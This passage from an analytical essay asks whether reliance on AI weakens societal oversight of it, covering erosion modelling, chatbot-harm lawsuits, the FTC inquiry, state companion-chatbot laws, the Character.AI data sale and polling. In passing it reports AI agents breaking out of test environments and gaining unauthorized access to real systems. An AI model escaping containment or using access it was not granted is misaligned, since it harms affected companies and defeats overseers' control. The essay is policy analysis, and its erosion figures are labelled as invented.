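To translate these numbers into a risk of disaster, we can assume that an institution's performance varies between crises along a bell curve, and that it corrects a failure whenever its performance is above a threshold. As in the earlier example, a dangerous failure has a 10% chance of arising, and the institution starts with a 90% chance of correcting it.

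| Fall in performance (standard deviations) | Chance of correction | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 1.00% |
| 0.004 | 89.9% | 1.01% |
| 0.04 | 89.3% | 1.07% |
| 0.055 | 89% | 1.1% |
| 1.03 | 60% | 4% |

*Invented figures, with the chance of a dangerous failure held at 10%.*

The last two rows match the earlier examples of the weak and strong readings. The three-link route through the public, at 0.004 standard deviations, is well below even the weak reading. A route through overseers' own use of AI has fewer links. With two links of 0.2 each, it would lower performance by 0.04 standard deviations, which is ten times as much and close to the weak reading. Neither route comes near the full standard deviation that the strong reading requires.

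The calculation leaves out the possibility that several routes operate at once, in which case their effects would add up. The result also depends on the units, because individuals within a country differ far more than national averages do. If individual differences were five times as large as those between national averages, a shift of 0.1 in everyone would move the national average by 0.5 on the scale that separates countries. The product would then rise to 0.02, still less than half of what the weak reading requires.

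### What could enlarge a small effect

Winner-take-all districts can turn small differences in votes into larger differences in seats. Durante and colleagues estimate that without entertainment television in the 1980s, Forza Italia's vote in 1994 would have been about 1.5 points lower. That would have cost Berlusconi's coalition 18 of the 463 district seats that the two main coalitions contested, or nearly 4%. The same method puts the loss at 61 seats in 1996 and 40 in 2001.

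Thresholds like these enlarge the average effect less than the examples suggest. A small shift changes the outcome only when the result would otherwise be very close, and Berlusconi's coalition lost in 1996 even with the extra seats. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.004 standard deviations changes the chance of crossing any threshold by at most 0.16 percentage points. The table already includes this kind of threshold. Defending the strong reading with thresholds requires showing that outcomes in AI oversight are usually very close.

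Feedback could produce a larger effect. If a decline in oversight leads to further decline, and each round adds a fraction *k* of the previous one, the total is the first effect divided by (1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.5, the effect doubles. *k* would have to be about 0.93 to raise 0.004 to the weak reading's 0.055, and 0.996 to reach the strong reading. Mitchell and colleagues' loop has this form, but nobody has estimated its *k*. The formula fails for populations that can tip from one stable state to another, as in Biswas's model, where a small push might cause most people to stop checking. Tipping is the most plausible way for a small effect to become a large one, especially in workplaces.

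Long exposure could make the first link larger. The Italian children lost about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy, and the loss lasted into adulthood. Using that figure instead of 0.1 raises the product from 0.004 to 0.01. A generation that grew up with AI from infancy might change more than that, and its members will eventually be the legislators and engineers as well as the voters.

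### How much time the erosion has

The effect of childhood exposure builds up over decades. Italians who were under 10 in 1985 only began to vote around 1994, and few would have held senior positions until much later. A child who is eight in 2026 will reach voting age in 2036. If the risks from AI peak before then, today's children will have little influence on how societies handle them.

Recent progress makes an early date plausible. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR reported that AI's time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Three years at that rate would bring ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and doing well on them does not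 necessarily make a model dangerous, but the pace is far faster than that of any change Olken or Durante and colleagues studied.

If reliance on AI steadily lowered an institution's performance by 0.2 standard deviations over 20 years, its performance would be only 0.03 standard deviations lower in a crisis three years from now, and 0.15 lower in one 15 years from now. A short timeline therefore weakens the argument about slow social decline, but not the argument about supervisors who approve an agent's work without reading it, because that can happen within weeks. A short timeline also leaves less time to adapt, although some legislatures have already passed laws on chatbots.

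AI's effects on society may arrive more slowly than its capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. If they are right, slow erosion has more time to do damage, and the condition of institutions matters more. Governments would also have more time to repair those institutions, and the program in the Philippines made villagers more willing to cooperate in only six months.

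## How visible harm from chatbots has strengthened oversight

Harm from chatbots can also make a society better at overseeing AI. When a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the parents can sue, reporters can cover the story, and legislators can write rules in response. The lawyers and officials involved learn how AI companies work, and some of the powers they use also apply to other kinds of AI. Visible harm could therefore make society more likely to correct a larger failure.

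Even a small gain in oversight could offset slow erosion. In the invented figures for how effects shrink along the chain, the route through the public lowered the chance of correction by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and one competent team of investigators might raise it by more. But lessons from chatbots help with larger dangers only if the powers, skills or public attention carry over to other AI.

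### From deaths to lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the maker of Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The same reasoning could apply to other AI software that injures someone. But a trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

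In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the press covered suicides linked to AI that month, even though prominent scientists had been warning about extinction since 2023. Search data usually show interest relative to its peak, so "near zero" may just mean much lower than in August 2025. The timing also doesn't prove that the deaths caused the searches.

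Later lawsuits alleged that chatbots endangered strangers as well as users. Axios' *AI safety goes to court* (2026) describes a father's claim that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack before the son took his own life. Axios suggests that such cases could push Congress to set national standards before states or judges do. By June 2026, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and its chief executive over alleged safety failures, according to AI Week in Review's *Recursive AI Goes Public & The Backlash Gets Lawyers* (2026).

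### What the inquiries and laws allow

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The companies had 45 days to respond, PPC Land reports. An FTC commissioner had already called for a study of the chatbots' effects on children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

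As Lennett (2025) explains in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, such orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a specific enforcement action. The power long predates chatbots and covers most businesses. In January 2024 the FTC used it to examine partnerships between AI developers and cloud computing companies. But the 2025 inquiry covers only companion products and services, so the FTC would have to authorize a new one to ask the same companies about other risks, such as AI agents that escape from test environments. Staff who had spent months on the first inquiry would already know whom to ask and what records to demand.

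California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also publish and follow a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 they must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide procedure and regular reminders, but the state's attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

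More state chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025, would require companies to check users' ages and would bar minors from AI companions. China's July 2026 rules go further than these American measures by forbidding services from encouraging emotional dependence.

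| Measure | Power | Use beyond companions |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability lawsuits | Injured people or their families seek damages | Potentially any AI product that injures someone |
| FTC orders of 2025 | The agency compels companies to answer questions | These orders no, the underlying power yes |
| California's SB 243 | Users sue, and operators report every year | General assistants that can act as companions |
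| New York's companion law | The attorney general seeks daily penalties | General assistants that simulate a lasting relationship |
| China's rules of July 2026 | The state restricts emotional and romantic services | Little beyond humanlike services |

None of the three companion laws would let an official withdraw an AI system because it had become dangerous to society in general. They could still help indirectly by giving officials practice reading companies' records and enforcing deadlines.

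General laws are easier to apply across different uses of AI. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Eight weeks later it issued a similar order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI made the service unavailable in Italy for about a month while it made changes. Both orders relied on European privacy law, so Italy didn't need a new law. The regulator used the same power to restrain a companion app and then a better-known general assistant, though the first order may not have prompted the second and neither concerned a catastrophic danger.

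A law that covered only apps marketed as companions would miss most of the people who confide in AI. In Kirk and colleagues' British survey, far more of these people used general assistants than companion apps. SB 243 avoids part of this problem because it covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, regardless of how the company advertises them. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has many uses beyond these, so the law plausibly covers it, but a company could argue otherwise in court.

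### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker gave state officials a chance to act together. The company filed in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Their notice only reserved their right to object.

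On 24 November, California's attorney general announced that 42 attorneys general had asked the court to reject Character.AI's planned auction. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the sale would have included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data also included risk scores for users the company had flagged, even though its privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the only disclosed bidder was a company set up one day before Character.AI's maker selected it.

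In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer would receive adults' data but not minors' accounts or data. The objection may have led to that exclusion, though the company had other reasons to offer it, including new state laws and its 2025 decision to end open-ended chats for users under 18.

The coalition will probably help future oversight more than the terms of this sale will. It included officials from 41 states and the District of Columbia, among them California, Florida, New York and Mississippi, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They relied on existing privacy and consumer protection laws, which also apply to companies that don't offer AI companionship. If a failing AI company tried to sell the weights of a dangerous model, the same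 officials would already know one another and have recent experience in bankruptcy court. They might still lack legal grounds to stop the sale, because a model's weights are not users' private data.

Bankruptcy also limits what lawsuits can achieve. It generally pauses cases against the company, and people with claims may recover only part of what they are owed. The same limit would apply to a much larger company after a catastrophe. A firm worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion in damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of lawsuits would give the firm too little reason to prevent the disaster.

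### Child safety groups and catastrophic risk

People who worked on harm to children have since taken up the danger of human extinction from AI. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. One of the groups was the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. The groups' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, had sued the chat platform Discord over child safety in 2025, when he was New Jersey's attorney general.

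Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices that was not written for AI. It cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the suit succeeds, a court could halt development before a catastrophe instead of awarding damages afterward.

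However, the complaint opens with AI agents, not companion chatbots. In July 2026, the agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company's platform. The groups might have sued over those agents even if no chatbot had harmed a child. The lawsuit therefore better supports the general claim that visible harm leads to demands for oversight than the narrower claim that harm from companion chatbots does. The request may also fail because it is so broad.

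### The surge of September 2026

In September 2026, when more than a billion people used AI, a warning about extinction drew a huge response. This suggests that reliance on AI had not made the public complacent about its dangers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million.

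Politicians from both parties responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

The public and its representatives could clearly still be alarmed despite heavy use of AI. But the surge can't show whether reliance had weakened their response, because nobody knows how strongly they would have reacted if they had used AI less. Many of the post's views also came from people who scrolled past it or shared it to mock it.

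Recent events had made the danger easier to imagine. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Many Americans were also angry with the industry about data centers. By the time Coxon resigned, 64% of respondents to one survey opposed building them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Lichtenberg notes that people who gave warnings in 2023 and 2024 could not draw on such anger.

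Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one. The size of the response is therefore weak evidence that people had judged the danger for themselves, and a society that depends on cascades may miss warnings that don't spread. Mrinank Sharma, who led the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His announcement drew about 1 million views.

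Critics objected that Coxon's warning was too vague to lead to good rules. Fortune (2026) quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who said that Coxon had given no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct, and that general fear would lead to "terrible policy". Lawsuits over individual deaths have an advantage because plaintiffs have to say what the product did and what the company should have done differently.

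### What heavy users want

Polling suggests that frequent users of AI are almost as likely as Americans overall to want more regulation of it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025. The share was 62% among frequent users and 57% among people who said they love the technology.

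If frequent use caused the whole difference between frequent users and the public, and everyone became a frequent user, support for more regulation would fall from 66% to 62%, still a large majority. The true effect could be smaller, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it often. It could be larger if, without AI, frequent users would have been more worried than the public, though nothing in the poll suggests this.

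Frequent users were much less anxious, however. Among them, 40% felt more hopeful than anxious about AI, and 26% felt more anxious than hopeful. Among people who rarely or never used it, 11% felt more hopeful and 58% more anxious. This gap may matter more than the small difference in support for regulation, since anxious people have a stronger reason to attend a hearing or change their vote. The poll didn't separate people who confide in AI from those who use it for work, so it can't show whether emotional reliance affects anxiety about AI or support for regulation.

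Other polls also found broad support for regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 Americans in the last week of September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

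How people rank AI against other issues is a better guide to political pressure than whether they want regulation, because they can support regulation without giving it priority over anything else. In December 2025, only 7% of people in Navigator's polling named AI among the five issues that most needed attention from the president and Congress. The share was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The faster rise after August is consistent with alarm over Coxon's warning, but the earlier increase shows that concern was already growing. Even in October, far more people (61%) named inflation and the cost of living.

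In the September poll, 39% also said they could trust neither party to handle AI well. Navigator's respondents most often trusted independent experts to regulate AI (48%), ahead of a new federal agency (33%) and AI companies (21%). Distrust of parties and companies need not prevent oversight if it leads people to support independent inspection.

Democrats won back control of Congress in November after a campaign in which many had called for AI regulation. But Swenson (2026) notes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress had not yet regulated the technology. The events of autumn 2026 showed that Americans could still notice a danger and broadly agree that it needed a response, but it is not yet clear whether their government can carry one out.

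### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Attention to harm from chatbots could weaken oversight of larger dangers if people can worry about only one of the two. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the reverse, whether attention to the larger dangers reduces concern about immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity and others read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how serious they would be.

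In two of the experiments, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In one experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was only borderline significant after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the larger experiment that followed. Throughout, participants were more convinced that AI could cause immediate harms than existential ones.

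The result doesn't show whether concern about immediate harms reduces concern about extinction. Data from another group in the experiments, which read only about immediate harms, could help answer that question, but the article doesn't report how those headlines affected concern about existential risks. The immediate harms in the headlines didn't include damage to relationships, and reading one set of headlines is a weak substitute for following a year of news about teenagers' deaths.

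Trippenbach and colleagues, who include campaigners, argue that everyday harms are the best way to interest people in AI risk. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. This method only ranks the messages, so those about extinction may still move some people. The test also came almost a year before Coxon's warning, which suggests that extinction can hold public attention once visible incidents make it seem concrete. People who demand safer chatbots for children won't necessarily go on to demand inspections of the most powerful models.

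Crowding out is more likely in legislatures than in people's minds. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a committee has limited time and a politician may need only one achievement to show voters. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* warns that if Congress passed a chatbot bill, politicians could claim to have acted on AI while partisan disputes kept blocking action on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and extinction risk. It suggests this was a likely reason Cruz voted for the GUARD Act.

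State laws offer some evidence that regulating companion chatbots doesn't keep legislators from addressing larger risks. In 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later it enacted SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. New York also passed laws on both subjects that year. Legislators in these states evidently had time for both, though they have long regulated technology more actively than Congress. The narrower bills might still have taken time from stronger ones.

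### Harm without a plaintiff

Visible harm starts this process because someone can identify a victim, a date and a product. The man in the opening example, who stopped calling his candid friend, has no injury to show a court and may not know that anything is wrong. Reporters would have little to write about his case, and legislators would receive no letters about it.

Even a victim who does suspect the chatbot would struggle to prove it. In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. When the only evidence is a raised rate of harm across many people, courts often look for at least a doubling of the risk. If *R* is the rate of harm among users divided by the rate among similar people who don't use the product, the chance that it caused a given user's harm is roughly

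1 − 1/*R*

which exceeds one half only when *R* is above 2. Suppose that 20% of people are severely lonely without AI and 22% with it. *R* is then 1.1, and the chance that AI caused any one user's loneliness is about 9%. Among a million users, 20,000 would be lonely because of the product, yet each of them would probably lose in court.

Governments can sue over such harm on behalf of everyone, but they may take decades to do so. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but the states and the tobacco companies didn't reach their main settlement until 1998. Doctors could also count the deaths tobacco caused, whereas the loss of an honest friend is much harder to record, and a general decline in trust could have many other causes.

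The current rules mostly reflect the acute cases that prompted them. A procedure for responding to suicidal users helps a person in crisis, but it does nothing for someone who slowly stops asking other people for advice. A break every three hours won't affect a user who chats for 20 minutes every evening. China's ban on encouraging dependence comes closer to addressing gradual harm, although officials would have to decide when ordinary warmth starts to encourage dependence.

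Regulators' powers to demand information are better suited to gradual harm than lawsuits are. The FTC, for example, could ask companies for the results of internal trials that compare the social lives of people using warmer and cooler versions of a model. Such data could reveal an average change that no individual user would notice. But officials who respond mainly to deaths and public alarm may never ask for it.
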